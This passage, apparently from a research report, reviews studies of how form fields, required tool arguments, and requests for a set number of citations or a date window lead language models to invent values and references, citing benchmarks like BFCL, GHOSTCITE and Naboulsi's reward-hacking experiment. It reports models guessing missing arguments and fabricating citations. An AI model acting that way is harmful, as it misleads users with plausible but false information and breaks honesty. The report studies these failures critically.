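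Researchers have also argued about whether required formats make models worse at reasoning. As Usman recounts, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that format restrictions lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, and later work debated the size of the loss. Anthropic says in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* that its version has no impact on performance. The questions in this dispute have right answers, so the errors are mostly failed reasoning rather than fabrication.

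A model that fills in a form accurately from a source can still invent values when the source is missing. GPT-5.5 filled in Usman's ticket form correctly when it had the transcript, but invented a sentiment when it did not.

The two problems probably also need different remedies. If a format leaves a model no room to work out an answer, the developer can add a field for reasoning steps before the answer, as OpenAI suggests. But GPT-5.5 fabricated in Usman's trials even at a high reasoning setting.

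Usman argues that formats affect honesty far more than they affect accuracy, but the argument depends on GPT-5.5's jump. The contrast would be much smaller for a typical model in the study.

### Required arguments in tool calls

A tool is a function that a model can ask other software to run, such as a weather lookup or a flight booking. The developer describes each tool with a schema, and the model calls the tool by writing its name and a value for each argument. A required argument is therefore a slot that the model must fill to make the call. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and the model requests the weather for New York in degrees Fahrenheit.

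The tool then returns real data about New York. If the model reports the temperature without mentioning the city, the user gets an accurate figure for what may be the wrong place. Checking the reply against the tool's output would not reveal the error, because the two agree. This hardly matters for the weather, but a guessed flight date or payment recipient could be expensive, and the user may not see the guess until the program has acted on it.

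Strict mode prevents models from inventing argument names, but not from inventing values. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* promises that a passenger count will arrive as the number 2 rather than the word "two", but the model may still have guessed how many people are travelling. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) gives an example of an invented name. A user wanted page 5 of a message board, and the model passed the 5 as `page_size`, an argument the tool did not have, so the tool returned an error. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends strict mode for faults of this kind. An invented value of the right type usually produces a normal-looking result instead of an error, so a team that turns on strict mode may see its errors disappear while its models go on guessing values.

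One advantage of tool calls over forms is that the model can normally ask the user for a missing value instead of making the call, even if the tool's schema is strict. A developer can remove this option by forcing a call. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the reply then contains no text or thinking before the call. Several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reject requests that force a call, so they can always ask the user.

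### Benchmarks with missing arguments

The best-known test of tool calling, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, has a category of 200 conversations in which the user leaves out a value that a call needs. A model can fail these conversations in many ways, so a low score doesn't imply a high rate of fabrication. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, passed 8% of the conversations with a missing value and only 10% of the ordinary ones, so most of its failures probably had nothing to do with the missing value.

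*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) tests whether models hold back when a needed value is missing and act when it is present, using 107 pairs of cases, one with the value and one without. Its seven models scored between 70.1% (Gemma 4 E4B) and 82.2% (Qwen3.8-Max) on these pairs, with GPT-5.4 at 81.8%. Qwen3.8-Max beat GPT-5.4 by one decision out of 214.

These scores look better than they are, because a model that always called the tool would score 50% by being right in the half of cases where the value was present. GPT-5.4 made 39 wrong decisions. If all of them were calls without the needed value, it went ahead in 36% of the cases where it should have held back. The share is lower if some of the errors were needless questions. A model that goes ahead is not always fabricating, since it sometimes finds another legitimate way to finish the task. Crediting such workarounds raises the scores by 1.4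 to 2.7 points, counting missing values and missing functions together.

The scoring method can greatly change how well a model appears to perform. *PROOF-Gen* (2026), a study of training data for small models, explains that under the leaderboard's own scoring, a model fails any turn where it should make a call but doesn't, whatever it writes instead. Gemma 4 E4B passed none of that study's 60 conversations with a missing function in any of three runs. Yet in *Asking Earns Nothing*, it made the right decision 65.5% of the time across cases with and without a missing function, so it correctly held back in at least 31% of the cases where it should have. The two studies selected their conversations differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

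Small differences in the official scores mean little. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) compared pairs of runs of the same open model under conditions that should have made no difference. Depending on the model, 22 to 147 of the 800 conversations switched between pass and fail.

*When2Call* (2025) tests the decision with multiple-choice questions. The model can answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question, or report that it can't answer. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always a hallucination. The test is quick to run and easy to reproduce, but it lists the honest options for the model, which a real conversation doesn't do. It also can't show which values the model would have invented, because the model only picks a type of behaviour.

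Other tests use a second language model as a judge. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), the researchers tell the judge which values they withheld, and it rates from 1 to 5 how well the tested model asked for them. The lowest score covers guessed values, placeholders and plain failure, so the average doesn't show how often the model invented something.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an invented argument. In the weather call for New York in Fahrenheit, the invented city fails under the rules of *UniACE* (2026), an evaluation framework, but Fahrenheit could pass as a reasonable default. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations, would count both as hallucinated because the user mentioned neither. It even counts an airport code as hallucinated if the code doesn't appear in the conversation. That is too strict for this report, since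 a model that turns "Heathrow" into "LHR" is basing the value on its knowledge.

*CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling models, is just as strict about defaults, and it also treats "N/A" or "unknown" as a missing argument. This makes sense for a tool call, because a booking system can't use an unknown date. But an escape value that would be honest in a form is an error here, so the model has to ask or give up. Hallucination rates based on these different rules aren't comparable.

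These results show that fairly capable models sometimes go ahead without a value they need, but not whether the schema makes them do so. The tests vary what the user says or which tools are available, but not whether an argument is required. To measure the schema's effect, someone would have to give a model the same incomplete request twice, with the argument required in one version of the tool and optional in the other.

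### Asking instead of guessing

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says that Opus is much more likely than Sonnet to notice a missing argument and ask for it. Sonnet might also ask, especially if the prompt tells it to think before calling a tool, but it might instead infer a value. Forcing a call removes both the thinking and the chance to ask, which is another reason not to force calls when arguments may be missing.

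The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Define tools* recommended Opus 4.8 for ambiguous requests and noted that Haiku models may infer missing arguments. Anthropic gives no rates. The guidance doesn't match Usman's results well, since Haiku 4.5 refused every form for the posts. Either Haiku behaves differently with tools than with forms, or the advice describes the Haiku models only loosely. A developer would need to test the exact model and tool.

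Developers can also train models to ask for missing arguments. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) describes a way to produce the training data. A language model removes some of the arguments from a complete request, then writes an exchange in which the assistant asks a short question and the user supplies them. The method also checks for calls that contain invented values or placeholders.

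However, models can learn to ask badly. *AskToAct* (2025) notes that they often request information the user has already given or miss the detail that is absent, and attributes this to training on flawless conversations. Needless questions also inconvenience users, which is a good argument for UniACE's tolerance of reasonable defaults. A model looking up the weather can assume Fahrenheit and mention this in its reply, since the user can easily correct it, but it should ask before making a payment to an unnamed recipient.

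## Requests for citations, with counts and date limits

If a user asks for five papers on a subject and the model can correctly cite only two, it can list those two and stop, or make up three more. It can't get the missing references from the user, as it could get a passenger count for a booking tool, because the user wants to learn from the model which papers exist. The made-up references will usually look right, since references follow a very regular pattern of authors, title, journal and year.

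References are easier to check than most statements because software can look each one up in a database of published work. Some experiments on citations are therefore much larger than those on forms. These experiments leave little doubt that models invent many references, but how much of this the request causes is less clear.

### Answers with and without a request

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser instructed them to list at least eight papers per topic from memory and to cite only papers they were confident existed. The experiment produced 69,557 citations, which Naser looked up in three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This share was lower for AI (26.6%) than for structural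 engineering (50.1%), whose papers probably appear less often in training text.

But many of the unconfirmed citations are real. Naser scored each match from 0 to 100 and confirmed only those at 80 or above. In a sample of 75 citations that scored from 65 to 79, another model with web search judged 71 genuine. If such near matches count as real, the range shrinks to 9.3%–23.8%, and Haiku 4.5 drops to 22.8%.

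For comparison, Naser had the same models explain the same topics under instructions that included "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." None of the 3,030 explanations contained a citation that the software could recognise. Naser concludes that hallucinated citations are "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", but the result shows only that the models followed this instruction. It doesn't show what they do when a prompt doesn't mention references.

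Even without the ban, this comparison could only show that a request for references creates slots for them. An answer with no references can't contain an invented one. In the earlier formula for the average number of fabrications, $(n-k)\,q$, the ban sets the number of slots $n$ to zero, so the result is zero for any $q$. To find out whether the request makes a model less truthful, Naser would have had to check the explanations too. An explanation of wind loads on bridges could contain an invented finding with no author attached, and this test would not detect it.

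In Naser's results, 74.1% of citations were unconfirmed when the prompt asked for recent advances, and 55.0% were when it asked for the most influential papers. The rate for all 69,557 citations is only about 42%, too low to be an average of those two rates alone. Naser doesn't explain this, but the total probably includes a third task, in which the models picked five papers from a supplied list and had little opportunity to invent any.

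A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose there were as many requests with a list as without one, so that a model gave eight papers from memory for every five from a list. If all the listed papers were real and the rate from memory was midway between the two above, the overall rate would be

$$\frac{8}{13} \times 64.6\% \approx 40\%.$$

That is close to the reported 42%. If the explanation is right, each model's rate also mixes the two tasks. The rates would then understate how often references written from memory went unconfirmed, and a model that wrote few such references would look better than it is. GPT-5-mini produced 3,555 citations, fewer than half as many as GPT-4o-mini.

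### The same question with four endings

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran a better-controlled experiment, keeping the models and questions the same and changing only the end of the prompt. The 900 questions were divided equally among US case law, scientific papers and medical research. In each field, a third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third real but obscure ones, and a third works that do not exist. Naboulsi searched several databases to make sure that the works in the last group did not exist.

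Twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) answered every question. They form three families, each with a base model and three post-trained versions. Two families build on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the third is OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI.

The first prompt was the question alone. The second added a request for at least two academic citations, with authors, year, title, and venue or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). The third included a request for at least three substantial paragraphs but no mention of sources. A fourth included permission to admit uncertainty. The experiment produced 43,200 answers.

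Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation. An answer with no citations counted as honest. The estimated rates were:

| Models | Question alone | With a request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |

These figures come from a statistical model that gives each field and type of question equal weight. The raw rates show the same pattern, rising from 39.5% to 68.9% for post-trained models and falling from 15.8% to 2.5% for base models. The contrast also appears in all three fields.

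For post-trained models, this is strong evidence of a format effect, though its size depends on how Naboulsi checked the citations. Naboulsi originally planned to accept any citation that the databases matched. But 8 of the 20 he checked by hand were fabricated, so a language model with web search rechecked the matched citations that could change a result. Without that correction, the fabrication rate rises by about 25 points (from 31.7% to 57.2%) instead of 40. In another sample, about a fifth of the citations that the checking model called fabricated were real, according to labels that Naboulsi alone supplied.

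The base models rarely cite anything, and an answer without citations can't count as fabricated, so their low fabrication rates are not evidence of honesty. Across all four prompts, the OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version of the same model. The two Llama base models gave one in about 20%. When the prompt asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing.

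Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Its raw rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when citations were requested, much as the post-trained models' rates did, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. With all fifteen checkpoints included, the fall for base models nearly disappears (11.9% to 10.1%), but the rise for post-trained models is almost unchanged (35.2% to 74.9%). It would therefore be wrong to claim that base models in general fabricate less when asked for citations.

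The question-only prompt is also a more natural control than Naser's. It neither requests nor forbids references, yet about 68% of the answers contained at least one. The questions were about particular papers and court cases, so they invited citations more than a request to explain a topic would. Still, models do cite, and fabricate, without an explicit request.

### Longer answers and unanswerable questions

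A request for citations might also lead to a longer answer, which has more room for invented references. The prompt that asked for three paragraphs tests this. Among post-trained models, it produced an estimated fabrication rate of 45.5%, compared with 34.3% for the question alone and 73.8% for the request for citations. These estimates weight the questions slightly differently from the table. Asking for more text therefore raises the rate by about 11 points, and asking for citations raises it by about 28 more. Without the correction to the checking, the 28-point difference falls to about 13.

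This result may not hold for commercial models. In a pilot with one of Anthropic's Haiku models, asking for a longer answer raised the odds of fabrication more than asking for citations did. Naboulsi planned to test other closed models but never collected the data.

The type of question makes a large difference as well. The next table gives the raw rates, with base and post-trained models combined.

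| The question concerns | Question alone | Request for citations | Request for three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16% | 45% | 14% |
| A real but obscure work | 29% | 51% | 30% |
| A work that doesn't exist | 55% | 61% | 68% |

For questions about real works, asking for length changes almost nothing, whereas asking for citations adds more than 20 points. The rise for well-known works is perhaps the most surprising, because the models had the best chance of producing a real reference for those. One possible reason is that the prompt requires at least two citations, and a model may be able to cite the famous paper on a subject but not a second one.

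Even on their own, questions about non-existent works lead to an invented citation in more than half the answers, so a request for citations can't add as much as it does for other questions. The question already prompts the model to invent details because it assumes the work exists, much like the question about a meeting between Nietzsche and James Watt. Asking for three paragraphs raises the rate more than asking for citations does (68.1% against 60.8%), possibly because the model has to write at length about something that doesn't exist.

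Base models may account for part of this reversal, since they nearly stop citing when asked for references. But Naboulsi's published coefficients imply the same reversal for post-trained models alone. Asking for citations therefore matters more than length on average, but not for questions with a false premise.

### More citations, more chances of an invented one

Naboulsi's way of counting affects the size of these results. One invented citation is enough to make a whole answer count as fabricated, so an answer with more citations has more chances to fail. If each citation has a probability $q$ of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with $n$ citations contains at least one invention is

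$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.4$, the chance of at least one invented reference is 40% for one citation, 64% for two and 78% for three. A request that only made the model add a second citation would therefore raise the measured rate by 24 points, even though the model would be no more likely to invent any given reference.

The request did have roughly this effect on the number of citations. About two thirds of the answers contained a citation with or without it, but those that did averaged 2.2 citations when the prompt asked for them and 1.3 when it didn't. The prompt for a longer answer raised the average only to 1.4, so the number of citations probably explains part of that prompt's lower rate too.

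The formula overstates the effect if invented references tend to occur in the same answers. For example, a model may invent both references on a subject it has learned nothing about and neither on a subject it has learned well. If the references in each answer were either all real or all invented, adding a second one wouldn't change the rate.

Naboulsi repeated the analysis, adjusting for the number of citations. In the set of fifteen checkpoints, the request had raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much for post-trained models as for base models. After the adjustment, the figure was 2.28. Naboulsi rightly warns against reading this as the effect independent of citation count, because the request itself changes the count. The drop still suggests that the extra citations account for much, but not all, of the effect.

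Naboulsi's analysis uses the answer, not the individual citation, as its unit. The share of citations invented under each prompt would better show how much it helps to ask for fewer references.

### Exact counts and date windows

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested how the terms of a request affect whether models fabricate citations. They gave four models 144 questions, such as "What evidence supports...", across six subject groups. Each answer had to consist of a short text and a list of references in fixed fields. The basic prompt asked for exactly five references. Another version added a range of publication years, which typically spanned five years and always ended in 2025. A third asked for a survey of the field, organised by approach, with eight references.

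Software searched two databases for each of the 17,443 citations to check whether the reference existed. The table shows the percentage that the software could verify.

| Model | Five references | Five, with a date window | Eight, survey style | All constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
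| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

(The last column also includes an instruction not to claim access to memorised training documents, which had only a small effect alone.)

Some of the remaining citations are real. The software could neither confirm nor reject 36% to 61% of the citations. When Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand, they judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, and couldn't settle the other 15. The true share of existing references is therefore somewhat higher than the table shows, but the large differences between columns should remain.

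Adding a date window had the clearest effect. The share of references that could be verified fell by more than two thirds for Claude Sonnet and to nearly zero for GPT-4o. Yet at most 2.7% of references fell outside the window, and the models still gave almost exactly five references each. A program that checked only the number, the fields and the years would have accepted nearly all of these lists.

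A date window changes the question as well as the form of the answer, so this isn't a pure format effect. A paper from 1998 may be a good reference for the original question but fall outside the window. A model is also less likely to have learned recent papers, since they may have appeared after its training data ended or too late for many other texts to mention them. In the formula, the window lowers $k$, the number of slots that the model can fill from knowledge, while $n$ stays at five. The models evidently filled most of the difference with references that no one can find.

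Naser also found that all ten models did worse, by between 12 and 24 points, when the prompt asked for recent advances from 2020 to 2025 than when it asked for the most influential papers. The date window may not account for the whole gap, because the prompt also changed the kind of paper from "influential" to "recent". Both studies still support being more suspicious of a list of recent papers than of a list of classics when the model has no search.

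The effect of an exact count is much less clear. Zhao and colleagues asked for a fixed number of references in every prompt, so they couldn't compare the results with those from an open-ended request. With all constraints combined, Llama 3.1 gave an average of 7.99 references when asked for eight, although the researchers could verify fewer than one in a hundred in the databases. Measuring the effect of the count would require asking the same question with "exactly five references" in one version and "up to five" in the other.

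### Why survey style helped one model

Increasing the number of citation slots from five to eight affected models differently. The share of verifiable citations fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5 but rose from 38.1% to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o's share showed no clear change.

The survey request may have suited Claude Sonnet because it allowed a wider choice of papers. A question about the evidence for one claim has few good references, while a survey of several approaches can include the standard works on each, which a larger model is more likely to have learned. If so, the survey raised both $n$ and $k$, and $k$ rose faster for this model. Qwen 2.5 could apparently cite few additional real papers. This is only a guess, since Zhao and colleagues changed the style and the number of references at the same time.

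The improvement also depends on how one counts. Claude Sonnet's answers went from about 1.9 verifiable references out of five to 3.8 out of eight. The number of verifiable references doubled, but the number that the software couldn't verify also rose, from 3.1 to 4.2. The longer list helps someone who plans to check every item, but anyone who copies it without checking ends up with more bad references, even though a higher percentage of the list is verifiable.

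### Lists of 10, 20 and 30 references

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, tested longer lists. They asked 13 models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science, and extracted 331,809 citations. Their software flagged a citation as invalid if it found no paper with nearly the same title. This check seems fairly reliable, since the researchers reviewed 400 of the flagged citations by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

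Half of the citations were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.8%. The length of the list had no consistent effect. The table shows the percentage of invalid citations for some of the models and the average for all 13.

| Model | 10 references | 20 references | 30 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
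| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46 | 45 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 60 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75 | 66 | 71 |
| Average of 13 models | 53 | 53 | 54 |

GPT-5 is the main exception, but its rate is highest for 20 references, not 30, so even for GPT-5 a longer list isn't always worse. Xu and colleagues think the results suggest that the problem lies in the models' knowledge of the literature rather than the number of references requested.

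That conclusion is compatible with Naboulsi's because the two studies measure different things. Xu and colleagues report the share of references that are invalid, which is close to $q$ in the formula for several citations. Naboulsi reports the share of answers with at least one invalid reference. If 53% of references are invalid at every length, a list of 30 contains about 16 invalid references, three times as many as the roughly 5 in a list of 10.

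If a model listed the papers it knew first and invented others only when it ran out, longer lists should contain a larger share of inventions. For most of these models they didn't, which suggests that the models mix real and invented references from early on. Cutting a list of 30 to its first 10 entries may therefore not raise the share of real references much, although Xu and colleagues didn't report how validity changes with position in the list.

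The experiment didn't test requests for fewer than 10 references, and even 10 may be more than many models can fill with real ones in a narrow field. Going from no references to one, or from one to five, could matter much more than going from 10 to 30.

The wording of the prompt may also have raised all the rates. It required the exact number of references, forbade an empty list, and ruled out explanations or apologies. It also asked for "realistic and credible references", which a model could interpret as a request for references that merely look real. The link and DOI fields accepted null, but a model had no way to report that it had run out of papers. These conditions are good for comparing models, but an ordinary user's request would probably leave a model more room to stop early.

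The absolute rates in these studies are hard to compare because the subjects, prompts and matching rules all differ. DeepSeek-V3.1 has an unverified rate of 28.9% in Naser's data and 14.2% in Xu and colleagues', while Llama 4 Maverick has a lower rate in Naser's data (33.5%) than in Xu and colleagues' (45.8%). A single "citation hallucination rate" for a model therefore means little without the request that produced it.

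### Which models the results describe

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Naboulsi's main results come from open models of the Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 generation, and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and small open models. Xu and colleagues included stronger systems, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have since had successors. Naser tested somewhat newer small and mid-sized models but left out the largest ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. The rates are therefore poor estimates for the best current models, but requests for recent papers should still be harder for them, for the same reasons.

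Newer models may well do better, but not always. In Naser's data, the unconfirmed share fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. If near matches count as real, the Haiku shares drop to 19.2% and 22.8%, but the newer model's is still higher.

Models that can search the web, which many people now use, may still invent citations even though they can find real papers. Xu and colleagues repeated their test with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the average invalid rate was slightly higher (54.8% against 52.7%). However, they reached the models through an intermediary and caution that its settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools. Naboulsi cites stronger evidence from Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of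 the time even though they search a database of cases before answering. Those rates include errors other than invented cases, but they are high enough that a lawyer should open every case on the list.

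## Which parts of a reference are invented

Most of the rates above come from classifying each reference as either real or invented. But a reference has slots for the authors, the title, the venue (a journal or conference), the year and often an identifier such as a DOI. A model can fill some of these slots correctly and make up the rest.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a reference from a paper accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The table compares this reference with the real record.

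| Field | In the reference | Real record |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Nine names, from Mario Paolone to Costas Vournas | Correct for a real paper |
| Year | 2020 | Correct for the same paper |
| Title | "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" | Wrong |
| Journal | *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems* | Wrong |
| Volume, issue, pages | 35(5), 3627–3635 | Wrong |

The model that presumably wrote this reference would not have hit on nine real co-authors by chance, so it had probably learned the list. It then seems to have filled in the other fields with values that suit power engineers, because each field a model writes makes some values more likely in the next. A title about power system stability is likely to follow these names, whether or not these people wrote such a paper.

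If this account is right, repeating a request should bring back the same learned references but different made-up ones. Naser gave the same model each request three times. Of the references that appeared in at least two of the answers, 88.9% had a confirmed match, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once.

### Three kinds of false reference

A reference can be false in three main ways:

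- **The work does not exist.** No paper has that title, even if the authors are real people, as in the power systems example.
- **The title is real but the authors belong to another work.** A reader who searches for the title finds a paper, but by different people.
- **The work is real but a detail is wrong.** Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked Gemini 3 Flash for the entry of a well-known 2012 paper. It gave pages 539–547 instead of 548–556, which is the right length in the wrong place.

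Some references mix real and invented details. Another of Ansari's examples cites a real paper about MuSR, a reasoning test, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it, and lists a 2023 conference instead of the 2024 one where it appeared.

Whether a study counts such a reference as false depends on its rules. Naboulsi accepts a real work with a wrong year or venue, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because together they identify a work that doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues compare only the titles, so they would accept both. Naser's score, which must reach 80 out of 100 for a confirmed match, is

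$$\text{score} = 60\,t + 20\,a + 20\,y,$$

where $t$, $a$ and $y$ measure from 0 to 1 how well the title, authors and year match a real record. The next table applies the three rules, assuming that a wrong year earns no points.

| Reference | Naboulsi | Xu and colleagues | Naser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real title, another work's authors | Fabricated | Valid | 80 if the year is right, otherwise 60 |
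| Real work, wrong year | Real | Valid | 80 |
| The MuSR reference | Probably real | Valid | About 70 |

Ansari counts the MuSR reference as false, and it would remain unconfirmed under Naser's main threshold. It would probably pass under the other two rules.

### How the dividing line changes a rate

Naser sorted the unconfirmed citations into bands by score. The last column, calculated from Naser's totals, gives each band as a share of all 69,557 citations.

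| Score | Naser's description | % of unconfirmed citations | % of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probably a real paper | 58.3 | 24.3 |
| 50–64 | Corrupted version of a real title | 31 | 12.9 |
| 30–49 | Loosely inspired by real work | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Below 30 | No detectable resemblance | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The share of these citations counted as false would be 41.7% with a cutoff of 80, 17.4% with a cutoff of 65, and 2.5% if only citations that resembled nothing were counted.

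The 17.4% is probably closest to the share of works that don't exist. The model with web search accepted nearly all of Naser's sampled near matches but only 8 of 75 citations from below 65. Applying both proportions to the whole set gives about 17%.

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones. The evidence supports this well for the top band but less well for the next one down. The databases Naser searched are so large that a made-up title of ordinary technical words will often resemble some real title by chance. Scoring titles that a person had invented would show how much resemblance to expect by chance.

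Models also differ in how closely their erroneous citations resemble real papers. GPT-5-mini had the lowest overall rate of unconfirmed citations, but 37% of them were only loosely inspired by real work, compared with 1% to 3% for nearly all the other models.

### Accuracy by field in BibTeX entries

BibTeX is a plain-text format for storing references, with a named field for each part. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for the BibTeX entries of 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The prompt gave the title and first author, so the models had to find or remember the rest.

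Rao and Callison-Burch checked nine fields of each entry against publishers' and library databases, accepting details from either the preprint or the published version. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. Gemini got 88.9% of fields right, GPT-5 81.4% and Claude 80.4%. The table gives the percentage correct for eight of the fields, with the three models combined.

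| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 91.1 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
| Venue | 87.6 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 |

The author and title figures need careful reading because the prompt supplied part of the answer. It named the first author, and the author field counted as correct if it had that person's surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy fell to about 80%, partly because models shortened the author list. Most title errors were small differences in wording or formatting.

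Page numbers show the largest drop between highly cited and recent papers, from 93.2% to 41.4%. This is probably because many texts mention a famous paper's authors and title but fewer give its pages, so a model learns page numbers only for very well-known papers. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2025 study by Niimi that fits this explanation. In that study, GPT-4.1 without search mostly invented the details of papers with fewer than about 100 citations, but recalled the details of papers with more than about 1,000 nearly word for word.

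The gap remained even though the models used search for more than 97% of the recent papers. Rao and Callison-Burch think models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory instead of copying them. They can't confirm this because the companies' search tools don't show where each value came from.

Fabrications were a minority of the errors. The models left out 10.1% of the fields and invented a value in 1.8%. The issue number was missing most often (24.9%), while pages had the highest rate of invented values (4.5%). The request did not specify which fields the entry had to contain, so a model could leave one out and still return a usable entry, whereas Usman's forms did not allow omissions. The comparison is only suggestive, since these models could search and nobody asked them for the same entries with every field required.

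### Whether errors cluster

Of the 1,372 BibTeX entries with an error, 65.2% had only one or two faulty fields. In the rest, which had three or more, the errors often had a common cause. If the first author was wrong, the title was also wrong 71% of the time. But if the title was wrong, the first author was wrong only 33% of the time, because many title errors were minor.

Several details in a reference can be wrong together because the model returned the entry for a different paper. When asked about a study of cancer recurrence after kidney surgery, GPT-5 gave the title, journal, volume, pages and DOI of another paper on nearly the same subject, by the same first author and from the same year.

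Rao and Callison-Burch found only 14 such substitutions (1.0% of the faulty entries), but this is probably an undercount because they required at least three fields to be labelled as coming from another paper. In the GPT-5 entry, the model that judged the fields gave this label to the title, journal and DOI but marked the volume, issue and pages as fabricated, although they came from the same wrong paper. A similar entry with one fewer recognisable field would not have been counted.

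Ansari classified 66 of 100 false references from NeurIPS as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible but non-existent title.

Ansari also reports that every reference combined several kinds of failure, but the coding made this result almost inevitable. Ansari, the only coder, gave each reference both a primary and a secondary category. For 50 of the 66 wholly invented references, the secondary category was a plausible title, which is hardly a separate error when the whole reference is made up. In one case, a 2023 article credited to "Nanda, N.", the title may be the only thing wrong. So most of these references had several wrong fields, but the study doesn't show that all of them did.

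The two studies' results differ largely because their references were chosen differently. Rao and Callison-Burch named a real paper in each request, which made a model less likely to invent a whole work. Ansari's references came from GPTZero, a company whose software flags citations that it can't find, so a real paper with one wrong page number probably wouldn't have entered the sample. Neither study shows what share of all faulty references have one wrong field and what share have many.

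Ansari uses "hijacking" to describe an identifier that works but leads to a different paper, and lists it as a secondary feature of 29 more references. Chance may explain many of these. The preprint archive arXiv numbers its papers in sequence within each month, so a made-up number in the right format will often belong to some paper. A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real.

A false reference can come from somewhere other than the model that wrote it. Ansari traced one to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected the reference. The model may have learned it from that preprint, and so had a source for it, though a bad one. The NeurIPS authors may also have copied it themselves, or two models may have produced the same plausible title.

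### False references in published work

One of the largest audits so far is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), which is separate from the date-window experiment by Zhao, Tang and Qian. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, which hold preprints and journal articles from most of the sciences. The researchers estimate that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in papers in these archives in 2025.

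They did not identify 146,932 false references one by one. They searched for each title in two large databases, removed references to news articles and other non-academic sources, and looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. Some titles still had no match, but this was also true before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues likewise found invalid citations in AI and security papers from as early as 2020. To allow for such ordinary errors, Zhao, Wang and colleagues counted only the increase since November 2022:

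$$N_t = R_t\,\epsilon_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the number of references in month $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ is the rise in the share without a match. For arXiv in August 2025, the rise was 0.39 percentage points, or 3,353 references out of roughly 860,000. The other rises were 0.21 points for bioRxiv, 0.27 for PubMed Central and 1.91 for SSRN, an archive mainly for the social sciences.

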